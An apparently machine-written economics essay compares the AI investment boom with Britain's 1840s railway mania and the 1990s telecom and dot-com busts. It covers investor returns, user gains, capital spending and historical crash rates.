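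## Comparing AI with the British railway boom of the 1840s

People arguing about whether AI is a bubble often bring up Britain's railways. In the usual account, which the economics writer Tim Harford summarizes in *Are bubbles good, actually?* (2025), investors got carried away in the 1840s and some lost heavily, but Britain ended up with railways. The bubble historians he consulted were less positive. The usual account also confuses what passengers gained with what shareholders lost, and it leaves out what the railway companies earned.

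A better comparison separates what users gained, what the operating companies earned, what those companies spent on building, and what investors got back. An analyst compares the railway boom with AI on each of these, then lists the differences between the two technologies, such as how long the equipment lasts.

### Share prices, calls and construction

The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, Britain's first modern passenger line, opened in 1830, and a burst of investment followed in the mid-1830s. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko describes this burst in *This time is different* (2010) as wildly speculative yet profitable for investors, which helps explain their confidence ten years later.

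By 1844 harvests were good, interest rates were low and railway dividends were rising. Parliament had to approve every new line, because companies needed the legal power to make landowners sell. Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway in 1843, and Parliament approved another 805 miles in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846. In November 1845 *The Times* published a list of 1,263 new projects. They would have cost £563 million, slightly more than Britain's GDP that year.

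An index of established railway shares in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) rose 72% between January 1843 and August 1845, while shares in other large companies rose 16%. A broader index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) then fell by two-thirds, reaching its low in April 1850.

Investors in a new line paid a 10% deposit and promised the rest in installments, known as calls, as the company built the line. Suppose a share costs £50 and the deposit is £5. If a fully paid share would now sell for £60, the investor's £5 stake is worth £15, because a buyer would still have £45 to pay. If a fully paid share would sell for £40, the stake is worth minus £5. Once Parliament had approved the line, the first subscribers stayed liable for later calls even if the price had fallen. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the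 railway mania*, argues that small deposits enlarged the boom by letting many companies raise money at once. The calls later pushed prices down, probably because many investors had to sell shares to pay them.

Construction peaked in 1847, two years after share prices. The figures come from Odlyzko (2010), in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*.

| Year | Railway spending | Share of GDP | Miles open | Railway revenue | Revenue per mile |
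|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5.0 million | 1.0% | 2,148 | £5.0 million | £2,328 |
| 1845 | £13.1 million | 2.4% | 2,441 | £6.1 million | £2,499 |
| 1846 | £30.0 million | 5.2% | 3,036 | £7.5 million | £2,470 |
| 1847 | £43.9 million | 7.3% | 3,945 | £8.4 million | £2,129 |
| 1848 | £33.1 million | 5.7% | 5,345 | £9.8 million | £1,833 |
| 1849 | £24.8 million | 4.2% | 6,032 | £11.4 million | £1,890 |
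| 1850 | £13.1 million | 2.5% | 6,621 | £12.7 million | £1,918 |

According to Odlyzko, at the peak the railways employed about twice as many construction workers as the British Army had soldiers, and individual investors supplied almost all the money. The financial crisis of 1847 barely slowed the work because many shareholders still expected large profits. When they later gave up that hope, finishing a half-built line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it.

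### What the railway companies earned

Between 1845 and 1850 railway revenue doubled, but the length of line and the capital invested both grew more than 2.7-fold. The table shows revenue per mile falling 23% over those five years, whereas *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) gives a fall of 40%, from £3,470 to £2,080. The larger figure is probably more accurate, because Dionysius Lardner, who surveyed the industry in 1846, put revenue on existing lines at about £3,000 a mile.

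New lines did much worse than old ones. The promoters of the East Anglian Railway told Parliament that it would cost £8,786 a mile and bring in £1,070 a mile each year. It cost £18,342 a mile and brought in £687 a mile in 1855.

Odlyzko estimates that new lines generally cost about 50% more than planned and brought in 30% to 40% less revenue. Running costs took about half of revenue instead of the expected 40%. Suppose promoters planned a line that would cost £100,000 and earn 7% a year. They would have expected annual revenue of about £11,700 and running costs of £4,700. With typical errors, the line would have cost £150,000 and brought in £7,600 a year, half of which would have gone on running costs. The remaining £3,800 would have been a return of 2.5%.

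For a while, established companies' dividends hid the problem. Campbell found that they averaged 4.4% of the shares' face value at the start of 1843, reached 7.3% in July 1847 and fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. They peaked late partly because companies usually paid no dividend on shares issued for a new branch until the whole branch was open, but counted the revenue from any finished part at once. In one of Odlyzko's examples, a company has 250 miles in service but pays dividends on the capital for only 150. If each mile cost £20,000 and made a profit of £1,000, the company could pay 8.3% on that capital, although the lines were earning only 5%. Cloud companies' profits get a similar boost today because depreciation on their newest equipment has barely started.

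Some companies also committed fraud. Investigators showed in 1849 that George Hudson, the most powerful man in the industry, had falsified accounts and stolen from his shareholders. Odlyzko argues that such fraud concealed the poor returns for a time but didn't cause them.

### What investors got back

An investor who held the established railways' shares from the start of 1843 to the end of 1850 made about 7% in eight years, including dividends. The same money in large companies outside the industry made 57%. Someone who bought railway shares at the peak in August 1845 had lost 44% by the end of 1850, even after dividends. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway, one of Hudson's companies. They were issued at £50, rose to £120, and were worth £20 by late 1849.

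These established companies had good original lines but lost much of their profit by buying or building branches, often to keep rivals out. A committee of inquiry found that the York and North Midland's older lines yielded 7.0%, those Parliament approved in 1845 yielded 0.6%, and those approved in 1846 yielded less than 0.1%.

Some investors did well. People who subscribed to a new company before its shares were listed could often sell at a profit on the first day. Holders of bonds and preference shares (which pay dividends before ordinary shares do) nearly always did well too, as did shareholders whose companies were bought by larger ones at high prices.

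Campbell and Turner found little support in Parliament's lists of subscribers for the view that inexperienced investors were to blame for the boom. Merchants put up 31% of the capital, while clergymen and women, the groups often cited as naive investors, put up 1.2%. The top 4% of subscribers provided half the money. The lists don't record who bought the shares later, so inexperienced people may have had a larger part in the trading than in the original funding.

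Investors who held on after the boom gained less than is often claimed. Over the next two decades, dividends barely returned to their pre-boom level, and in the early 1870s the industry was earning about 4.5% on its capital. James Morrison, a member of Parliament, had predicted in 1846 that railway profits might reach £28 million a year within 20 to 30 years. Profits reached that level in 1875, but investors in the boom had been hoping for about that much by around 1850. People who bought the shares cheaply in the 1870s made good returns for the next couple of decades.

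### What passengers gained

Economic historians estimate users' gains with a method called social savings, which Robert Fogel and Albert Fishlow first applied to American railroads in the 1960s. They compare the cost of moving people and goods by rail with the cost of moving the same people and goods without it:

social saving = (old price − new price) × quantity moved by rail

Gary Hawke did this calculation for England and Wales, for the year 1865. His estimate for passengers was 1.6% of GDP if a first-class train seat was as comfortable as a seat inside a stagecoach, and 5.8% if it was more like a private hired carriage. He preferred the higher figure.

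Critics objected to the comparison with private carriages, which cost six times as much as coaches. When Fishlow used a lower carriage price, the saving fell by half. Another historian, Terry Gourvish, concluded that the figure could lie between 0.6% and 14.2%. Leunig (2005), in *Time is money*, noted that third-class passengers would have walked rather than paid for a coach. That correction and better figures for coach costs cut Hawke's estimate by two-thirds, to about 2% of GDP if the starting point is 5.8%.

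Rail passengers who would otherwise have walked saved time, not fares. Hawke gave that time no value, because most workers had fixed hours and couldn't turn a faster journey into extra pay. But modern studies suggest that people value free time at about half their take-home wage. On that basis, Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, put the passenger saving in 1912 at 14% of national income, with 10 points from time and 4 from fares. He attributes about a sixth of the growth in economy-wide productivity between 1843 and 1912 to the railways.

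When a price falls sharply, the social saving overstates what users gain. Suppose 100 people a day pay £1 for a journey that used to cost £8. The social saving is £700 a day. But if demand falls 1.3% for every 1% rise in price, only about seven of them would have traveled at the old price, and the true gain is about £155. Leunig (2010), in *Social Savings*, used one historian's estimates of this size for 1865 and found that the social saving was 4.5 times the gain to passengers. For 1912, the same kind of correction reduces the estimate from 14% of national income to 6%.

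That is still about as much as customers paid the railways for all passenger and freight traffic in 1905. It also took more than 60 years to build up, since most of it came from ordinary people making trips they could never have made before. Valuing each chatbot answer at a human expert's fee makes the mistake that the correction removes, because people ask chatbots many questions they would never pay an expert to answer.

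### The forecast that investors could have checked

By August 1846 it was clear that railway companies would have at least £200 million of capital in use by about 1850. Investors hoped for a return of about 10%, or £20 million a year. If running costs took a third of revenue, the railways would need £30 million a year from customers. In 1845 they had taken in £6 million.

Odlyzko argues that investors could have tested the £30 million against traffic on the roads. Promoters employed "traffic takers", who counted the coaches and goods on existing routes and forecast a new line's revenue from them. In the 1830s traffic takers had assumed that railways would carry twice as many passengers as the coaches did, and by 1845 revenue on several lines was within 5% to 10% of their forecasts. The same rule gives a figure for the whole country:

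- Tax records imply that stagecoach passengers traveled about 358 million miles in 1834.
- Twice that distance, at the usual fare of two old pence a mile (there were 240 to the pound), would bring in about £6 million a year.
- Freight, in the same proportion to fares as in 1845, would add about £3 million.

The total is £9 million, less than a third of what investors needed. Railways actually took in £14.4 million in 1851. The rule's estimate was too low because it left out economic growth, but investors' hopes were much further off.

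Forecasts for single lines could still look sensible because traffic takers for rival companies were counting the same travelers. Promoters expected one branch to Harrogate to bring in £20,000 a year, but it brought in £10,557 because by then three lines served the town.

Lardner published a similar warning in October 1846. He calculated that the 9,000 miles Parliament had approved would need £27 million a year to earn even a 5% profit, and that passenger numbers would have to rise from 34 million to 153 million. Few people took notice. Most skeptics, including *The Times*, worried about how construction would be funded, and many assumed that the finished lines would be profitable. Supporters of the boom also said that traffic had beaten all expectations, which was true of passenger numbers but not of revenue, because people were making shorter trips at lower fares. Growth in AI use can mislead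 about revenue in the same way, because the price of each use keeps falling.

Campbell thinks investors were shortsighted but not irrational. He compared railway shares with other companies' shares in each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850. Judged by current dividends alone, railway shares were too expensive in 80 of those weeks. They were too expensive in none of the weeks once he allowed for the next two years' dividend growth, but in 41 once he allowed for six years' growth. So prices were consistent with investors forecasting dividends well for the next two years and poorly after that.

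The forecast was poor partly because most railways had paid dividends for only a few years, and the Liverpool and Manchester had paid 9% or 10% since 1835. Nobody in the summer of 1845 could have foreseen the potato blight that autumn or how severe the slump of the late 1840s would be. Campbell also found that the timing of the swings in railway shares doesn't fit Pástor and Veronesi's model, in which investors demand higher returns as a new technology spreads.

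The two views are partly compatible. Odlyzko says the evidence of coming losses was not conclusive until mid-1846, a year after share prices peaked, so buyers in early 1845 have a fair excuse. Investors who kept funding new lines in 1846 and 1847 have a much weaker one, because Campbell's test mainly covers established companies, and information about demand for new lines was available.

### How AI differs

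The table puts AI beside the railways. It uses figures for the five largest hyperscalers and assumes that American GDP is about $32 trillion.

| | Users' gain | Operators' earnings | Spending | Investors' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | about 2% of GDP in 1865 (passengers, before allowing for time saved); 6% by 1912 | about 2.5% on capital in 1850 | 7.3% of GDP in 1847 | 7% in total over 1843–1850 |
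| AI | about 0.6% of American GDP in July 2026 (consumers only) | clouds profitable, developers near break-even | about 2.6% of GDP in 2026 | not yet known |

The railway boom was much larger relative to the economy than the AI boom is. From 1845 to 1850 railway companies spent £158 million, or 28% of an average year's GDP. The hyperscalers' spending from 2024 to 2027, including forecast spending and spending unrelated to AI, comes to about 8% of a year's American GDP. A collapse in AI spending would therefore directly remove less work from the economy, though it could still do a lot of damage through share prices and debt.

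AI companies have less time to earn their money back than the railways did. If track lasts 50 years and investors want a 10% return, each $100 spent on it has to earn about $10 a year after running costs. AI chips that last five years have to earn about $26 a year per $100. By Odlyzko's 2010 figures, railway revenue per mile didn't regain its 1845 level until 1856. The lines were still usable by then, but a data center would have needed new chips about twice in those 11 years. After a crash, the longest-lasting assets would be the buildings and power connections, which are a much smaller part of the cost than the chips.

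AI revenue has also grown far faster. Railway revenue took five years to double, while Anthropic's quarterly revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026. This is the strongest reason to expect a better result than the railways had. But the revenue AI companies need is also rising quickly, and a few years of fast growth persuaded many railway investors that more would follow.

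The hyperscalers can fund AI spending from their older businesses, whereas most of the new railway companies had no other income. Railway subscribers had to keep paying calls for more money on their shares even after the price fell. Buyers of AI shares today don't face such calls, but an AI developer with a purchase commitment must likewise keep paying after its share price drops. The established railways show that a profitable old business doesn't protect shareholders if managers put its profits into much poorer investments.

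Competition is probably harsher in AI. The average rail passenger in the 1840s traveled about 15 miles, so a line competed mainly with others that served the same towns. A data center can serve customers hundreds of miles away, and many of them can easily switch to another model. Most AI developers therefore face direct competition, as the Harrogate branch did. The duplication of railway lines may have been hard to avoid. Although Britain's network was wasteful, Odlyzko (2016) thinks a central plan drawn up in the 1840s would probably have been worse, because most people at the time misjudged how demand would grow.

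## Comparing AI with the telecom and dot-com booms of the 1990s

Two booms with different faults overlapped in the late 1990s. Investors bought shares in websites that had hardly any sales, most of them without paying customers. Telecom companies had plenty of customers, but they badly overestimated how fast their traffic would grow and borrowed to lay far more optical fiber than anyone needed. People often treat the two booms as one bubble because prices fell together after March 2000.

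### Traffic that doubled every hundred days

In the late 1990s executives, journalists and officials repeatedly said that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or every hundred days. This was roughly true for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when the web was new. After that, traffic on the main American networks grew by about 100% a year, according to Odlyzko's *Internet growth*. Doubling every hundred days would have meant more than 12-fold growth a year.

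Odlyzko, who then worked at AT&T's research laboratory, refuted the claim with arithmetic. Doubling every three months from the end of 1994 would have multiplied traffic by almost 17 million by the end of 2000. If 500 million people were online, each would have been moving 1.5 million bits a second around the clock. Most had modems that carried at most 28,000 bits a second and typically used them for less than an hour a day.

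Few people could check the claim against data. Hecht explains in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that AT&T published its traffic figures while it was a monopoly, because it needed regulators to approve its expansion plans. Once it had competitors, the carriers kept their figures secret.

Hecht traces the claim to a 1996 report by the carrier WorldCom. Odlyzko (2010) found it in a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998, which credited WorldCom's internet subsidiary, UUNet, as he wrote in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. Three days later, he added that UUNet's executives had mostly been describing the capacity of their own network, and that the government paper presented this as the growth of all internet traffic. In late 2000, the head of Level 3, another fiber company, was still citing the claim to financial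 analysts as proof that the supply of fiber couldn't meet demand.

Most of the cost of a fiber route is digging, so companies buried many more strands than they planned to use at first. Meanwhile, equipment makers learned to send dozens of colors of light down one strand, each carrying its own data. Odlyzko's *What caused the telecom crash* estimates that between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, the length of long-distance fiber grew fivefold and the capacity of each strand grew 100-fold. Potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about fourfold.

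The growth rates he measured for 1997 are enough to reproduce the fourfold figure. The table sets total use at the end of 1997 to 100 and assumes each rate lasted four years.

| Use of American long-distance networks | End of 1997 | Growth per year | End of 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private lines leased by companies | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Telephone calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
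| Total | 100 | | 399 |

If internet traffic had doubled every hundred days for those four years, as the slogan claimed, it would have grown about 25,000-fold and total demand about 2,500-fold. A 500-fold rise in capacity would have been far too little, so anyone who believed the slogan would have expected a shortage.

### Dark fiber and bankrupt carriers

In June 2001 Deseret News reported that only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active. The glut was in long-distance lines, and homes and offices were short of the fast local connections they needed to use those lines.

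Some people in the industry disputed that there was a glut. A study by the consulting firm TeleChoice, reported in eWeek, found that 14 of 22 routes between the largest American cities were running at 70% of capacity. The study seems to have measured capacity by only the equipment that carriers had already installed. The research firm TeleGeography looked at what the cables could carry. Its estimate, cited in Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*, was that 10% of fibers had traffic and 10% of the channels in those fibers were lit, so carriers were using about 1% of the potential capacity.

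Prices suggest that the potential capacity mattered more. Light Reading cited another TeleGeography finding, that the cost of leasing a long-distance line fell by an average of 70% in two years. If demand doubled over those two years, the pace implied by fourfold growth in four years, a carrier that kept its market share would have earned 40% less from its leases.

Many carriers couldn't survive that because they had borrowed to build. Hecht quotes a speaker at a March 2001 industry conference who put the dubious loans for new fiber at about $250 billion. Equipment makers also lent to their own customers. In *Bubbles and Back Rooms*, Selland (2026) recalls finding a room full of new network equipment behind a closed Woolworths in a struggling upstate New York town that wanted to open a call center. The Canadian manufacturer Nortel had supplied the equipment essentially on credit. In the year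 to September 2001, Nortel's shares lost 93% of their value.

Global Crossing went from startup to bankruptcy in less than five years. *The Ghosts of Bubbles Past* (Sharp, 2026) reports that the company began in March 1997, sold shares to the public 18 months later and built a network that reached 27 countries. In 2001 it raised another $1 billion and declared the network "fully funded", but 221 days later, in January 2002, the company filed for bankruptcy, owing $12 billion. Its founder had sold $700 million of shares by then, and the remaining shareholders got nothing.

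WorldCom, which investors had valued at $168 billion in 1999, filed for bankruptcy in July 2002. It had hidden its losses with about $11 billion of accounting fraud. Most of its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar.

Starr (2002), in *The Great Telecom Implosion*, counted 23 bankrupt telecom companies, half a million lost jobs and a $2 trillion fall in the value of telecom shares. Newswise carried an estimate that investors might never recover as much as $700 billion of the $900 billion they had put into the industry. It added this loss to the $2 trillion, but the two amounts overlap because share buyers had supplied part of the $900 billion. The $700 billion is closer to what the economy wasted, because much of the $2 trillion fall reversed paper gains from only a year or two earlier.

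Telecom customers barely noticed the crash. Odlyzko notes that the industry's total revenue from services was still rising and that the mobile phone business was booming. The collapse was among the companies that sold equipment to the carriers. Investors valued JDS Uniphase, which made optical parts, at $181 billion in mid-2000 and at a few billion dollars a decade later.

### Shares in companies without sales

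The technology-heavy Nasdaq composite rose 86% in 1999 and closed at 5,049 on March 10, 2000. A chief analyst at Prudential Securities thought it could reach 6,000 by the end of the year. It ended 2000 at 2,470 and reached its low of 1,114 in October 2002, 78% below the peak. It didn't pass 5,000 again until 2015.

Many of the companies that had gone public had a website, a few employees and very little revenue. The online pet shop Pets.com sold $619,000 of goods between February and September 1999 and spent $11.8 million on advertising. It raised about $82 million by going public in February 2000 and closed that November. The idea was sound, since another online pet shop, Chewy, now sells more than $11 billion a year, but people who had bought Pets.com shares did not benefit from its success.

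Amazon and Cisco both survived the crash, and they show how much a company's success can differ from its shareholders' success. In 1999 Amazon was a young online retailer, while Cisco was already very profitable selling the equipment that directs internet traffic. The table uses closing share prices (Amazon's are not adjusted for its 2022 share split) and revenue from the companies' annual reports.

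| | Amazon | Cisco |
|---|---|---|
| Highest share price | $107, December 1999 | $80, March 2000 |
| Lowest share price afterwards | $6, 2001 | $9, 2002 |
| Revenue in the year of the peak | $1.6 billion | $18.9 billion |
| Revenue in 2019 | $280.5 billion | $51.9 billion |
| Value of the company at the peak, as a multiple of revenue | 22 | 29 |
| The same multiple at the end of 2019 | 3 | 4 |
| Share price at the end of 2019 | $1,848 | $48 |

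An investor who bought Amazon at its dot-com peak was down 94% within two years but had about 17 times the original stake by the end of 2019. An investor who bought Cisco at its peak was still down 40% then, before dividends, although Cisco's revenue had nearly tripled. Cisco's shares didn't close above their 2000 high until December 2025. Both companies' valuations fell to three or four times revenue as they matured, but Amazon's revenue grew 171-fold, which more than made up for the lower multiple.

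Anthropic's valuation is in the same range. On December 3 it was worth $2.17 trillion, or 27 times its October revenue run-rate. If the multiple eventually fell to four, Anthropic would need about $540 billion in annual revenue just to keep that value, with no return for its shareholders.

### What users gained

Sharp notes that much of Global Crossing's network is still in use. Buyers paid a fraction of the original cost for bankrupt companies' cables, so they could charge low prices and still make money. Cheap capacity helped later data-heavy services such as YouTube, which started in 2005, and Netflix's streaming, which started in 2007.

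*Valuing Consumer Products by the Time Spent Using Them* (2006), by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, estimates what the internet was worth to American consumers. Internet access took only about 0.2% of consumer spending in 2004, but people spent around 10% of their leisure time online, so most of what they gave up for it was time. Because an hour is worth more in wages to a high earner, the paper used how much less time high earners spent online to estimate how strongly use responds to the value of that time, and from that the gain to users. The estimated gain was about 2% of full income, which includes leisure hours valued at a person's wage. This was several thousand dollars per user, roughly ten times what spending data alone would suggest.

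Even at $2,000 each, 150 million adult users would have gained $300 billion a year, and in less than three years their gains would have exceeded the $700 billion lost on telecom investment. But this comparison overstates the boom's benefits. It generously values leisure at the full wage, roughly double the rate Leunig used for railway passengers. More importantly, most homes would have gone online without the surplus fiber, so the boom accounts for only part of the gain. The gain also went to different people from those who bore the losses.

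In the Stanford survey, American users of generative AI would need an average of about $1,500 a year to give it up. That is somewhat less than the estimate for the internet, at an earlier stage of adoption.

### How often booms end in a crash

Railways, fiber and dot-coms are famous because they crashed, so judging AI by a list of famous bubbles leaves out the booms that didn't crash. The comparison needs a list of booms compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended.

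*Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018) takes its title from the Nobel laureate Eugene Fama, who argues that nobody can identify a bubble in advance. It identifies 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares doubled within two years and beat the wider market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the industry's shares crashed, falling by 40% or more at some point in the next two years. Outside the United States, it identifies 107 cases, of which 53 crashed.

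On average, the 40 industries returned nothing over the next two years, which was also what the whole market returned. The average hides two very different groups, because the industries that crashed lost 42% and the others gained 46%. Fama is therefore right that a steep rise doesn't predict poor returns on average. It does predict a greater risk of disaster:

| Rise over two years, beyond the market's | Chance of a crash in the next two years |
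|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 53% |
| 150% | 80% |

Selling early can be costly even for someone who correctly expects a crash. In the 21 industries that crashed, prices first rose by another 30% on average. Software shares met the test in March 1999 and rose 59% more before they peaked. Healthcare shares met it in April 1978 and then gained more than 65% a year for three years.

Four of the 21 crashes were part of the boom of the late 1920s and four were part of the dot-com boom, so there are fewer than 21 independent events and the percentages are less certain than they look.

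Crashes are much rarer for whole national markets. *Bubble Investing* (Goetzmann, 2015) used returns from more than 40 stock markets, some going back to 1900, and included markets that wars and revolutions had wiped out. In 72 cases a market at least doubled in a single year. The next year, three of those markets (Argentina, Austria and Poland) lost at least half their value, and six doubled again. Five years after the boom year, 15% had lost more than half their value and 27% had at least doubled. In 460 cases a market doubled over three years, and about 10% of those had halved five years later, compared with 6% of all markets.

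*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) gives a much gloomier count. Gildea studied nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed a physical buildout, such as British bicycle-making in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s. Three in four of these booms ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of the peak.

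| Study | What boomed | Number of booms | Share that ended badly | What counts as ending badly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goetzmann | national markets, over three years | 460 | 10% | worth less than half, five years later |
| Goetzmann | national markets, over one year | 72 | 15% | worth less than half, five years later |
| Greenwood and colleagues | industries outside the US | 107 | 50% | a 40% fall within two years |
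| Greenwood and colleagues | American industries | 40 | 53% | a 40% fall within two years |
| Warren and Gildea | technologies with a buildout | about 200 | 75% | a bust |

The estimates differ partly because of their definitions. Goetzmann compares two dates, so he doesn't count a market that collapsed and recovered within five years as a crash, and he measures from the end of the boom instead of from a later peak. A national market also includes many industries that aren't booming. Gildea's count is the most comparable to AI because it covers technologies that needed heavy construction. But it may also be the most skewed toward busts, since an 18th-century bust probably left more records than a boom that faded quietly. The American industry figures are the most useful starting point for AI shares, and they imply that shares that have doubled relative to the market have about a one in two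 chance of a crash.

Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when companies had issued a lot of new shares, prices had become more volatile, the rise had accelerated, or newer firms had risen more than older ones. Sales growth, however, didn't help to separate American industries that crashed from those that didn't, which weakens the defence of AI shares based on revenue. The record share sales by SpaceX and Anthropic in 2026 are the kind of issuance that tended to come before a crash.

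### AI beside the two booms

AI spending has passed the telecom peak relative to American GDP. Wachter and Wachter estimate that telecom investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, and put capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers at 1.2% in 2025, 2.4% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027. In *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, Slok (2026) uses a lower telecom peak of 1.2% and expects hyperscalers to spend about 3% of GDP a year from 2027 to 2029. Both compare the companies' worldwide spending with American GDP, which makes AI look larger than if they counted only American data centers.

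| | Telecom | Dot-com shares | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | about 5% of fiber active in 2001 | little to fill | nearly all in use |
| Funders | carriers, largely with debt | buyers of new shares | profitable hyperscalers, with growing debt |
| Revenue | rising, far below forecasts | often almost none | large and growing fast, below what is needed later |
| Left after a crash | fiber that lasts for decades | software and experience | buildings and power; chips for about five years |

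The clearest difference is that fiber sat unused in 2001, whereas AI computing capacity is scarce. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service, and they consider this the main difference between AI and past busts.

They also calculate that revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centers that companies have committed to for the next two years. That implies yearly costs nearly four times today's. Google's cloud revenue has been growing faster than 64%, and Microsoft's and Amazon's more slowly. Companies could still cancel undelivered chip orders, which would protect them but hurt the chipmakers, much as the carriers' canceled orders ruined JDS Uniphase.

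Technical progress could create a glut even if customers stay. In telecom, better equipment multiplied what each fiber strand could carry, and AI companies are likewise getting much more work out of each chip. So far, AI customers have responded to lower prices by buying much more. Internet traffic didn't always respond as strongly to added capacity. When the Swiss university network tripled the capacity of its congested link to the United States in 1998, Odlyzko found only a brief spurt in traffic, which soon went back to nearly doubling every year. If firms adopt AI at a similarly fixed pace, more efficient chips would leave older ones idle.

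Optimists take comfort that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon can pay for AI spending with large profits from other businesses, which Global Crossing didn't have. But Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's AI Borrowing Binge Looks Like the Telecom Boom*, points out that AI borrowing has grown fivefold since 2023, and warns shareholders that lenders were repaid before them when telecom companies failed. Oracle and the neoclouds depend on debt and a few customers, so they resemble the telecom carriers of 2000 more than the other hyperscalers do.

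Revenue distinguishes AI from the dot-coms but only partly from telecom, which also had real revenue. Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026) makes this distinction and examines whether sales can grow fast enough to pay for the buildout. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI giving you dot-com déjà vu?*, the economist Joel Naroff says a dot-com needed little capital (Google started in a garage), whereas only the richest companies can compete in AI. He thinks the spending will pay off for a company that dominates AI as Google came to dominate search, but that competition will squeeze margins if several companies share the market. Either way, he expects a number of the big bets to fail.

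Telecom equipment also aged quickly, although the optical fiber lasted. Odlyzko noted around 2000 that carriers were still selling undersea capacity on 25-year contracts. With traffic doubling every year, a customer would need almost ten times as much capacity within about three years, so he advised writing off the contract over three years instead of 25. Anthropic's 20-year power contracts, which will outlast several generations of chips, carry a similar risk.

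In *What will an AI crash look like?*, Nandlall (2026) expects a repeat of the fiber bust, with huge losses for investors and cheap assets that utilities and infrastructure funds could use to power the next phase of growth. That is plausible for the buildings and power connections. But fiber's later owners could keep the cable, which was most of the cost, and raise its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. Anyone who bought an old data center would have to replace the chips, the most expensive part.
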